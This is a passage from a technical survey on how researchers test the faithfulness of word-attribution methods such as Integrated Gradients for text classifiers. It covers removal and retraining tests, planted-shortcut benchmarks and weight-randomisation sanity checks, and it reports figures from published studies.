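In the first model, a tester who removed one word at a time would see no change and conclude that neither word mattered, even though removing both changes the output by 1. A sufficiency test shows that "overdose" matters, which the comprehensiveness test misses here, because the output stays at 1 when only that word is kept.

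Real texts contain far more repetition than a two-word message. A young person in crisis may mention the same plan in a dozen places, so removing one mention may barely change the classifier's output. A low comprehensiveness score on such a chat could mean that the highlights are wrong, or that they are right but the chat contains other evidence. Testers can reduce the problem by removing more words, but this makes the remaining text less natural.

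### The out-of-distribution objection

A text with a fifth of its words missing is an out-of-distribution input for most classifiers. Suppose a model gives a chat a 0.90 probability of advanced suicidal engagement, and the probability falls to 0.40 when a tester replaces ten highlighted words with mask symbols. The model may have relied on the ten words as evidence, or part of the fall may be a reaction to the mask symbols that is unrelated to what the words meant. Comparing this fall with the fall from masking ten random words helps only partly, because masking ten content words in one passage distorts the text differently from masking ten words scattered through the chat.

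Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found this version of the objection too weak. For a particular trained model, they argue, the cause of the fall is not in doubt, because replacing the words changed the output. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned about those words from its training data, but the model learned nothing from that data about texts full of gaps. Its output on such texts depends heavily on things that nobody meant the explanation to reflect, such as its random initial weights.

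Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain its output for "terrible", the tester replaces the word with a mask symbol and compares the two outputs. The model never saw a mask symbol on its own in training, so its output for one depends largely on chance details of how training began, and this affects every explanation made this way. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because they communicate something other than what people take them to mean.

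The same argument applies to the tests. If a crisis service trained its classifier twice on the same chats, with different random starting weights, both versions might give a chat a score of 0.90. With the same highlighted words masked, one might give 0.30 and the other 0.80. The highlights would then have a comprehensiveness of 0.60 in one version and 0.10 in the other, and the service could not tell how much of that gap came from what the two versions had learned about the words.

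Testers also have to choose how to remove a word. They can delete it and close the gap, replace it with a mask symbol, set its embedding to zero, stop the model from attending to it, or average the outputs over likely substitutes. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in each of these ways and measured how much accuracy the models lost. For BERT on sentences from film reviews, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than mask symbols did. Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. So "x without r" in the formulas has no fixed meaning until the tester specifies the removal method, and two papers can report different comprehensiveness for the same highlights on the same model.

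### Removing words and retraining

One fix is to train a new model on texts with the highlighted words already removed, so that its training data contains the same kind of gaps. This method, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), came from image classification. If the attribution method has found the important words, the new model should perform worse than one trained on texts with random words removed.

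Retraining makes the problem of repetition worse. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a method may highlight "great", but a model retrained without that word can learn from "liked". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) therefore introduced Recursive ROAR in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. It masks the top 10% of tokens in every text, retrains the model, calculates new attributions with the retrained model, masks the next 10%, and continues until every token is masked. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should highlight "liked", which is then masked too. They tested the procedure on an artificial problem with four informative features that duplicated one another. Unlike ordinary ROAR, Recursive ROAR matched the correct removal order.

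They reduced each result to one number:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the floor)

The curves plot performance against the share of tokens masked, and the floor is performance with everything masked. A method that removed all the useful information at the first step would score 100%. A method no better than random highlights scores 0, and a negative score means it did worse than random. These are the results for RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT:

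| Task | Integrated Gradients | Gradient size | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 35.1 | 25.4 | 16.9 |
| Single sentences from film reviews (SST) | 32.9 | 26.1 | 18.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 56.7 | 50.7 | 41.0 |
| Diabetes, from hospital records | 26.1 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| Anemia, from hospital records | 12.5 | 18.2 | 8.8 |
| Artificial stories with questions (bAbI-1) | 48.2 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
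| Longer artificial stories (bAbI-2) | 42.0 | 57.8 | 48.1 |
| Longest artificial stories (bAbI-3) | −27.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 |

With the same type of model throughout, Integrated Gradients ranked first on the film reviews and sentence pairs and last on all three sets of artificial stories. Its score also depended on the type of model. On the sentence pairs, it scored 56.7 with RoBERTa and −13.9 with an older recurrent network. Madsen and colleagues concluded that nobody could recommend one attribution method in general, and that developers must measure faithfulness for their own task and model.

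The hospital records are the closest of these tasks to screening. On diabetes, Integrated Gradients scored less than half as much as gradient size. That result is uncertain because the 95% intervals are wide, at about 1 to 38 for Integrated Gradients and about 38 to 72 for gradient size. RoBERTa also read only the first 512 tokens of each record, and the records averaged over 2,000.

The worst figure in the table, −27.9, may be partly an artefact. Recursive ROAR calculates attributions for the correct label, so the masks can reveal that label. If the procedure masks "bad" in negative reviews and leaves it in positive ones, the retrained model can learn that "bad" signals a positive review. Madsen and colleagues saw signs of this in the longest stories, where performance rose slightly at 60% masking. They argue that the leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but cannot make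 it look more faithful.

Retraining also changes which models are tested. Recursive ROAR gives an average result for a series of other models with the same design, but a rejected applicant wants to know about the model used in her case. The test can help a developer choose an attribution method before building a product, but it cannot confirm the highlights on one letter. It also requires retraining at every step, which takes a lot of computation for large language models.

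### Training the model to accept gaps

A developer can avoid retraining the model for the test by training it in advance to handle missing words. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text with between 50% and 95% of its tokens hidden at random, and kept the original label. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 23 points.

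The preparation changed the scores of Integrated Gradients considerably. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages of text, the method's comprehensiveness fell from 0.17 to 0.12, while its sufficiency improved from 0.21 to 0.09. Across the five datasets in the main comparison, comprehensiveness fell on four and sufficiency improved on all five. Scores from models without this preparation therefore reflected how the models reacted to gaps in the text as well as the quality of the highlights.

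Integrated Gradients did poorly on both kinds of model. On the prepared BoolQ models, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.36. A search that tried many sets of words and kept the best reached 0.48, four times the figure for Integrated Gradients. The search had an advantage because it optimised the quantity that the test measures. Still, its score shows that these texts contained words whose removal mattered much more than removing the words Integrated Gradients ranked highest.

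Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) took the preparation further in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. During fine-tuning, when a developer adapts a general language model to a task, they left half the texts in each batch intact and masked a random share of tokens, from none to all, in the other half. The finished model can handle any amount of masking, so the tester can run the steps of Recursive ROAR on it without retraining. Performance on intact texts did not fall on any of the 16 datasets, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data.

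They also checked whether the model treated masked texts as normal. With every token masked, an ordinary fine-tuned model did worse than always guessing the most common category, but the prepared models did not. They then used a statistical test to compare the models' internal representations of masked texts with those of held-out texts given the same random masking. Only the prepared models passed consistently, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. A pass means that the test found no difference, which does not prove that there is none.

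On single sentences from film reviews, the average gap in performance between random masking and masking by Integrated Gradients was 32 points. The gap fell to 14 points when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. Without signs, the procedure removes words that counted against the model's answer as well as words that counted for it. A display that shows only the strength of each score, in a single colour, also omits whether each word counted for or against the answer.

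Two methods based on masking did better still on those sentences. Leave-one-out, which masks each word in turn and records the change, scored 52 points, and a search for the best masking order scored 56. On the bAbI-2 stories, all three methods scored 40 or 41. Masking methods can be expected to do well on a masking test, and a different definition of importance might favour a different method. But a developer who wants to tell users which words would have changed the output if hidden has good reason to hide words and report the effect.

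The bAbI-2 results also show how much a ranking can depend on the test. Under Recursive ROAR, Integrated Gradients without signs scored 42 on these stories, and gradient size scored 58. With the prepared models, they scored 98 and 96 respectively. Both tests used the same task and basic model, but the fine-tuning differed.

For screening, the main advantage of this repair is that the tester examines the model actually in use, and can do so for a single text. But the developer has to build it in, and a clinic that has bought an ordinary classifier cannot add it later without fine-tuning the model again, which produces a different model. Madsen and colleagues demonstrated the method only on RoBERTa, which learned to fill in masks in its original training. The method is likely to be harder to extend to generative models, which usually have no mask symbol.

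### Replacing words with other words

Tests of generative models can replace the highlighted words with other text instead of leaving gaps. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) fine-tuned a second language model, the editor, to fill in masked words so that the finished text fitted a given label. To test an attribution method on a positive film review, they masked the 10% of tokens that it ranked highest and had the editor produce a negative version. If the first model still classified the review as positive, they masked another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. A more faithful method should let the editor reverse the first model's output with fewer changes.

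The test used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small generative model from Google. One was fine-tuned for each task, and the other was a general version that follows instructions. For the fine-tuned version, on single sentences from film reviews, the editor had to change an average of 45.7% of tokens when Integrated Gradients chose them, 44.6% when they were chosen at random, and 33.5% when they were chosen by gradient size. Integrated Gradients also did about the same as random choice on full film reviews and news articles. For the general version, it did slightly better than random choice on full film reviews and about the same on the other two datasets.

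This is weak evidence against Integrated Gradients itself. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps along the path, well short of the usual minimum of 20. The 50% limit also brings the averages closer together, because every failure counts as 50%. The experiment does show that a developer who runs the method with so few steps can end up with highlights about as informative as random ones.

The editor did solve the problem of strange inputs for the general version. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of ordinary texts. By this measure, 93% to 99% of the sentences altered with mask symbols were out-of-distribution, compared with 1% to 11% of the editors' versions. The ranking of attribution methods also changed little between editors, but a lot between ways of blanking words.

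For the fine-tuned version, almost no altered texts counted as out-of-distribution, even those full of mask symbols. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, citing earlier research, note that fine-tuning also makes a model worse at recognising unusual text. The low count may therefore reflect a poor detector, rather than mean that the objection matters less for purpose-built classifiers.

A weakness of fluent replacement is that it adds new evidence as well as removing the old, because the editor is given a target label. If it turns "I feel fine" into "I feel hopeless", the change in output depends on "hopeless" as much as on the loss of "fine". The editor may also reverse the output by using a shortcut in the model.

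Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing any single replacement. Their attribution score compares the probability of the model's response to the real prompt with its average probability over every token that could have stood in one position. Tokens that fit the surrounding text count for more in the average:

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

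Averaging over possible replacements treats a missing word as unknown, so the model never receives text with a gap. But if the other words make the missing one almost certain, as in "I want to kill my___", the original word makes up most of the average and its score is close to zero, even if the model relies on it. Repetition therefore lowers scores in this test too, because it makes the missing word easier to predict.

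### What newer models show

The results from 2019 to 2024 come mostly from BERT, RoBERTa and other small models. Huang and Chan, who proposed Grad-ELLM, tested Integrated Gradients on larger generative models: Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral, with 7 billion. As a supplement to their main tests, they ran deletion and insertion on the two smaller models, removing or restoring 5% of tokens at a time. They recorded how often the model's answer changed, so here a high score is good for deletion and a low score is good for insertion. These are averages over two sets of film reviews and BoolQ:

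| Model | Deletion, Integrated Gradients | Deletion, random | Insertion, Integrated Gradients | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.245 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.213 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.252 | 0.238 | 0.152 | 0.224 |

Integrated Gradients was clearly better than random at choosing words that restored the answer, but barely better than random at choosing words whose removal changed it. On full film reviews, it was slightly worse than random at choosing words to remove for both models.

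Deletion and insertion use only the order of the tokens, so they ignore whether one word scored ten times as much as the next or almost the same. Soft tests use the sizes too. They treat each score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. In the test called Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the text, and otherwise the tester sets its embedding to zero. In Soft-NC, the same token has an 80% chance of being blanked. The tester then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap:

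H = (1/√2) × √[ Σ (√p_i − √p′_i)² ]

Let H_blank be the distance caused by blanking the whole text.

Soft-NS = max(0, H_blank − H_kept) / H_blank

Soft-NC = H_removed / H_blank

Soft-NS corresponds to sufficiency and Soft-NC to comprehensiveness, but a higher score is better on both. H_kept is the distance when highly scored tokens tend to be kept, and H_removed is the distance when they tend to be removed.

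Huang and Chan found that the original version of these tests unfairly favors methods that give high scores to many tokens. Such methods keep more of the text, which improves their Soft-NS result whether or not the high-scoring tokens are the right ones. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got 0.132 on Soft-NS, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and got 0.089, so random highlighting appeared more faithful.

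Their correction, π-Soft, raises every score to the same power, chosen so that the average equals a target, π. Suppose a four-word text has scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01, with an average of 0.27. Raising them to the power of one half gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.4. The order is the same, but the tester now expects to keep 1.6 words instead of about 1.1. Adjusting another method's scores to the same average makes the comparison fair. Huang and Chan repeated this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples at each, and measured the area under the resulting curve.

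On π-Soft-NS, Integrated Gradients beat random scores for all three models, averaging 0.50 against 0.43 for one of the smaller models, 0.46 against 0.37 for the other, and 0.60 against 0.51 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On π-Soft-NC, it beat random scores for one of the smaller models, tied with them for the other, and fell just behind them for the largest, at 0.37 against 0.38, so increasing the model's size did not fix the problem.

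The either-word model would produce this pattern. Integrated Gradients tends to pick words that are enough to support the answer, but the model can often reach the same answer without them. On a long crisis chat, such highlights would show a clinician some evidence that could have produced the output, but not that the output depended on it. But repetition is only one possible explanation. Huang and Chan used 16 steps along the path, again fewer than the recommended minimum. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the text remained, and Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed the extra context or the methods had ranked the top words badly.

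The corrected tests still blank embeddings, and lost evidence alone does not easily explain some of their results. On BoolQ, Integrated Gradients had a π-Soft-NC score of 2.15 on one of the smaller models. The formula divides by the effect of blanking everything, so a score above 1 means that removing part of the text changed the output more than removing all of it. The remaining words may have pointed to the opposite answer, or the fully blank text may sometimes have produced nearly the original output by chance, making the divisor tiny. The model may also have reacted to how unusual a half-blank passage is. BoolQ accounts for most of Integrated Gradients' lead over random scores on that model.

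### A score offered as proof

A product's comprehensiveness score can rise without any change to its predictions or highlights, so a high score from a vendor doesn't prove that the highlights are faithful. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients on BoolQ from 0.03 to 0.73 while the model's predictions and explanations stayed the same. A hospital choosing between two products with those scores would probably buy the higher-scoring one, even though its clinicians would see the same outputs and highlighted words from either.

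The hospital cannot tell the difference from the score or from a trial on ordinary patients' texts. It would need an evaluator with access to the model, who could find out how the vendor trained it and why it responds to missing words as it does. Even an honest score depends on how the tester removed the words, how many they removed, and from what kind of text, so the hospital would need those details, along with the score for random highlights on the same model.

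## Tests in which the right answer is planted

In a removal test, researchers don't know which words the model relied on, so a poor score may mean that the highlights are wrong or only that the text is repetitive. They can know the right answer in advance if they plant a shortcut in the training data and check that the model relies on it. They then see whether an attribution method gives the shortcut the highest score. In the covering-letter example, the researchers would add "Ref. B" to the letters and so know that those words should be red. Sarpong and Commey value this approach because it establishes what the model relied on, which passages marked by people cannot do.

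### How to plant a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in three English datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented tokens that did not occur in the data, such as "#0" and "#1", and used them in three kinds of rule:

- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same rule applies, but only if another invented token is also in the text.
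- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label.

To plant an ordered pair, they picked a review at random, chose an order for the two tokens, inserted them at random places in that order, and set the label by that order alone, so a positive review could be labelled negative. These extra texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two rules that use a pair of tokens, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model could not rely on one token alone.

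They then trained one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data, and tested both on new texts that all contained the shortcut. The models trained on mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, so they had learned the rule. The models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, so the other words in those texts did not help. On ordinary texts, planting the shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average.

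The main score is precision at k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

precision at k = (planted tokens among the k highest-scored tokens) / k

If the two highest-scored tokens in a review are "#0" and "boring", the precision for that review is 0.5, because only "#0" was planted. Bastings and colleagues averaged the precision over all the test texts. They also recorded how far down the ranking one must go to find every planted token. If "#1" is in 80th place, a developer looking at the coloured text will probably miss it.

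### What the methods found

These are the precision figures for BERT, using logits for the gradient methods, 1,000 steps for Integrated Gradients (IG) and 3,000 altered copies of each text for LIME:

| Data and shortcut | Gradient norm | Gradient mean | IG, zero baseline | IG, mask baseline | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentences, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Review sentences, token in context | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
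| Review sentences, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full reviews, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Full reviews, token in context | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Full reviews, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Wikipedia comments, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Wikipedia comments, token in context | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
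| Wikipedia comments, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The norm of the plain gradient, the simplest method in the table, scored at least 0.99 on seven of the nine tests and 0.87 at worst. IG with a zero baseline, the baseline its inventors recommend for text, scored between 0.29 and 0.59. That is still much better than chance, since random scores reached at most 0.10 in the same tests on an older type of model. But when review sentences contained a single planted token, IG ranked it first less than a third of the time.

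The baseline made a large difference. Replacing zeros with mask symbols improved IG on seven tests and left it unchanged on the other two. On full reviews, IG with the mask baseline found the single token almost every time, but for the token in context, a reader would have had to go down to about the 109th place in the ranking, on average, to find both planted tokens. With the padding symbol as the baseline, precision ranged from 0.14 to 0.79. With the mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit cut precision on the single token in Wikipedia comments from 0.70 to 0.28.

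Increasing the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 raised IG's precision by at most 0.02 with the mask baseline and logits, so inaccurate integration is unlikely to explain why IG missed the shortcuts. With a zero baseline, IG had the same precision as gradient times input on every test, so integrating along the path did not improve precision.

The two gradient columns differ only in the reduction, since both start from the same gradients for every token. Positive and negative values cancel out in the mean, and precision on the simplest test falls from 0.99 with the norm to 0.41. Bastings and colleagues blame such choices for another team's finding that attributions located a single planted token only 12% to 13% of the time. They tested IG only with the signed sum, so some of its deficit may come from the reduction rather than the integration path.

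The gradient norm is not reliable for every model. On LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, it scored only about 0.5 on all six tests with two-token shortcuts, while IG with a zero baseline scored between 0.67 and 0.95. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, but they did not test this explanation. Their results also come from one training run per model. Because the norm has no sign, it could not show whether "Ref. B" counted for or against the applicant.

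### More natural shortcuts and larger models

An invented token that always gives away the label is easy to find. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names instead. They trained GPT-2, a small generative model, on extracts from film reviews in which one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. With these names in 0.3% of the training texts, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the name linked to negative reviews replaced the original actor's. At a lower frequency, names that matched the label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

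Eshuijs and colleagues then put either the negative actor's name or a neutral name into 1,000 positive reviews and compared the scores each method gave the two names. IG separated the names less well than LIME did. It also did worse than the new method they propose, which finds the attention components that push the model towards a label and traces their output back to the tokens. They had designed that method after studying how GPT-2 processed these same names, which gave it an advantage that LIME did not have.

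Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues tested larger models by planting the answer in the prompt in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024). They gave six models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, a series of examples followed by a question. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. A single example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. A good attribution method should give that example one of the highest scores.

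IG found the deciding example less often than the other gradient methods on all six tasks, and the gradient norm usually found it most often. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on the larger models. When a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote out its reasoning before answering, IG ranked the deciding example first among the ten in 8.9% of cases and the gradient norm did so in 12.4%, compared with 10% expected by chance.

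The comparison put IG at a disadvantage, because Ye and colleagues used it to explain only the probability of the correct answer, while they used the other methods to explain why the model preferred the correct answer to the alternative. Their answer key is also less reliable than that of Bastings and colleagues. When they removed the supposedly deciding example from one task, the smallest Gemma model still got 98% of questions right if the correct rule was the one it favoured anyway. The example had not decided those answers, so a faithful method could not be expected to highlight it.

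IG's memory use also makes it hard to test on large models. *ICE* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for language models, left IG out for models of 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory.

### Texts with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, reversed the design and made texts in which no word or position could matter. One dataset consisted of 20-token sequences of "table", "the" and full stops in random order, another of full stops and commas, and a third of various punctuation marks. Every text had a random label. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same kind, ten times on each dataset. As expected, the models performed at chance.

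For each attribution method, they recorded which token scored highest in each of 1,000 test texts. If the method had no preference, each of the 20 positions would come top 5% of the time. Their main measure, Bias-agg, is the distance between the actual shares, P, and these equal shares, U:

Bias-agg = JS(P, U) = √[ ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ U log₂(U/M) ], where M = (P + U)/2

The score is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A method that always chose the first token would score about 0.92. One that chose from the first half of the text 70% of the time, with no preference within each half, would score about 0.17. The same formula measures preferences for particular words.

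Kamp and colleagues tested IG with and without the final multiplication by the input. The multiplied version corresponds to the usual formula. These are the results for position:

| Texts | Model | Plain gradient | IG, not multiplied | IG, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | BERT | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| "table", "the", full stop | ModernBERT | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Full stop, comma | BERT | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
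| Full stop, comma | ModernBERT | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Various punctuation | BERT | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Various punctuation | ModernBERT | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias of the six methods in five of the six cases. A plain gradient can be reduced to a token score in several ways, so this may not be the version that did so well at finding planted tokens. IG was less biased, but the multiplied version still clearly favoured some positions in four of the six cases. It also favoured particular words, with word bias between 0.04 and 0.21, compared with 0.02 to 0.18 without the multiplication.

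An attribution method may favor certain positions because the model's outputs depend more on them. Even in a model trained on random labels, the outputs may depend more on the first token than on the tenth. Kamp and colleagues therefore used a second measure, Bias-attr, which is a method's average distance from the other five methods on the same type of model. The methods disagreed, so they could not all be reflecting the same dependence on position in the model. Those furthest from the rest also tended to have the highest Bias-agg. This suggests that some of the bias comes from the methods, although they can also disagree because they define importance differently.

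Removal tests did not reveal the bias. On the punctuation texts, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, including the heavily biased plain gradient. The models had learned nothing useful, so their confidence hardly changed whichever tokens the tester removed.

Kamp and colleagues also trained the models to recognise statements about cause and effect, and the models learned this task almost perfectly. Each text contained three sentences, which appeared in all six possible orders, so an unbiased method should have given its top score to a word in each position equally often. The biases were mostly small, though with BERT the methods favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. In those texts, they also gave more of their top scores to punctuation and words such as "the". This matters for screening because most people screened may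 show no sign of the condition. Some word in each of their texts must still get the highest score, and software that stretches the colour scale to fit each text will colour that word as strongly as a real warning sign.

### Shortcuts nobody is looking for

In all the tests with planted answers, the researchers knew what to look for. A developer who has never heard of the "Ref. B" agency does not, and may examine only letters from other applicants. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images for one category. They counted a model as flawed if adding the shortcut to other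 images moved more than 85% of them into that category.

When the image contained a visible tag, IG's heat maps usually highlighted it. Their similarity to a map showing only the tag was 0.47 for knees, 0.67 for hands and 0.79 for dogs, on a scale where 1 means identical. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.77. None of the methods reliably showed that a model relied on the blurred background.

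To test whether heat maps reveal shortcuts that users don't know about, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from flawed and sound models on images without the shortcut. They concluded that the maps would not alert a user to the flaw. The IG results are hard to interpret because the similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but a user with only one model would have no sound model to compare it with and would not know which differences mattered.

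They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed model. The study used SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, rather than IG. Participants who did not know about the shortcut gave the flawed model a median rating of 3 out of 5 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. The heat maps made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Telling participants about possible shortcuts did not lower the median with SmoothGrad.

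In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied that the heat maps contain more information than people can see. For each shortcut, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their IG heat maps, and tested it on models left out of its training. It was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% on the other, even though many of the images did not contain the shortcut. They also showed that the earlier similarity measure could not identify useless explanations. On images without the shortcut, it gave 0.991 for ideal heat maps and 0.996 for random noise.

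Their detector does not solve the developer's problem, because it was trained on dozens of models with the same shortcut, and anyone able to build that training set would already know what to look for. The images were also much simpler than a medical scan or a crisis chat.

A hospital tag or "Ref. B" appears in one place, but cues in text can also be spread out. A dementia classifier, for example, might rely on short sentences or vague nouns throughout a long transcript. Precision at k cannot measure success when the cue is a pattern without a fixed set of tokens. Even for a planted pair, a perfect score shows only that the method highlighted both tokens, not that their order determined the label. Bastings and colleagues planted words partly to avoid this problem, since they doubt that a person could work out even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights.

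## Tests that retrain or randomise the model

Removal tests and planted shortcuts change the text, but researchers can also keep the text the same and change the model. Suppose an employer's classifier rejects a covering letter and the display colours "three months" red. If a technician replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, its output no longer relates to recruitment, so the colours should change. If they stay the same, they never depended on what the model had learned. Now suppose the employer retrains the classifier on the same letters from a different random start. If the new version also rejects the letter but the display colours "I do not drive" instead, the applicant could reasonably ask which phrase was the reason for the rejection.

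Few people would dispute that an explanation should change when the model's learned weights are randomised. It is less clear that two models making the same decision must have the same explanation, because they may compute it in different ways.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed two tests of the heat maps used to explain image classifiers. In one, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the heat map at each stage with the original. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a heat map for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how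 the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Plain gradients changed when the weights were randomised, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients (IG) gave mixed results. In its heat map for a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation. The ranking of pixels also stayed similar to the original when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A viewer would have thought that little had changed, although the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched the original.

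The outline remains because IG multiplies the gradients by the input's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, and a bright pixel can get a large score even if the gradients are noise.

A trained and a random network can also have similar heat maps because of the images used in the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a good method might highlight it for both networks. They therefore made tasks in which only a trained network should depend more on one part of the image than on the rest. In one task, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test but passed this one, because it highlighted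 the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one.

Yona and Greenfeld relied on sample images and did not test IG. If the test's outcome depends on the task and the data, a result from images is weak evidence about crisis chats. They also suspect that the test, when done carefully, is so easy to pass that it doesn't help anyone choose between methods.

On text, IG does better, at least when the software adds up the scores within each token. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on single sentences from film reviews and then randomised it layer by layer. The median similarity between the new token scores and the original ones was close to zero, though they used only about ten sentences. They suggest that embeddings have no strong pattern comparable to the outline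 of a bird, and that positive and negative values tend to cancel when added. This cancellation would not happen if the software took the norm of the scores instead of adding them, because the norm ignores their signs. A token whose embedding is far from the baseline could then score high even with random gradients.

### Two trained models and an untrained one

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested both requirements on text. They used four datasets: financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and short biographies that the model sorts into 28 professions. For each dataset they built classifiers on four pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. These models are the encoders, which turn a text into numbers. A two-layer head then turns those numbers into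 a category.

For each of the 16 combinations, they trained the classifier twice, changing only the random starting weights of the head. The two versions gave the same answer on 88% to 98% of the test texts. They then made an "untrained" model by replacing the weights in the first version's head with random ones and leaving its trained encoder unchanged.

They compared the top quarter of tokens from two models whenever both models gave the same answer:

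overlap = tokens in both sets / tokens in either set

If each model has 20 highlighted tokens and 14 of them are the same, the overlap is 14/26, or 54%. Two random quarters of a text would overlap by about 14%. These are the averages over the 16 combinations:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
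| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

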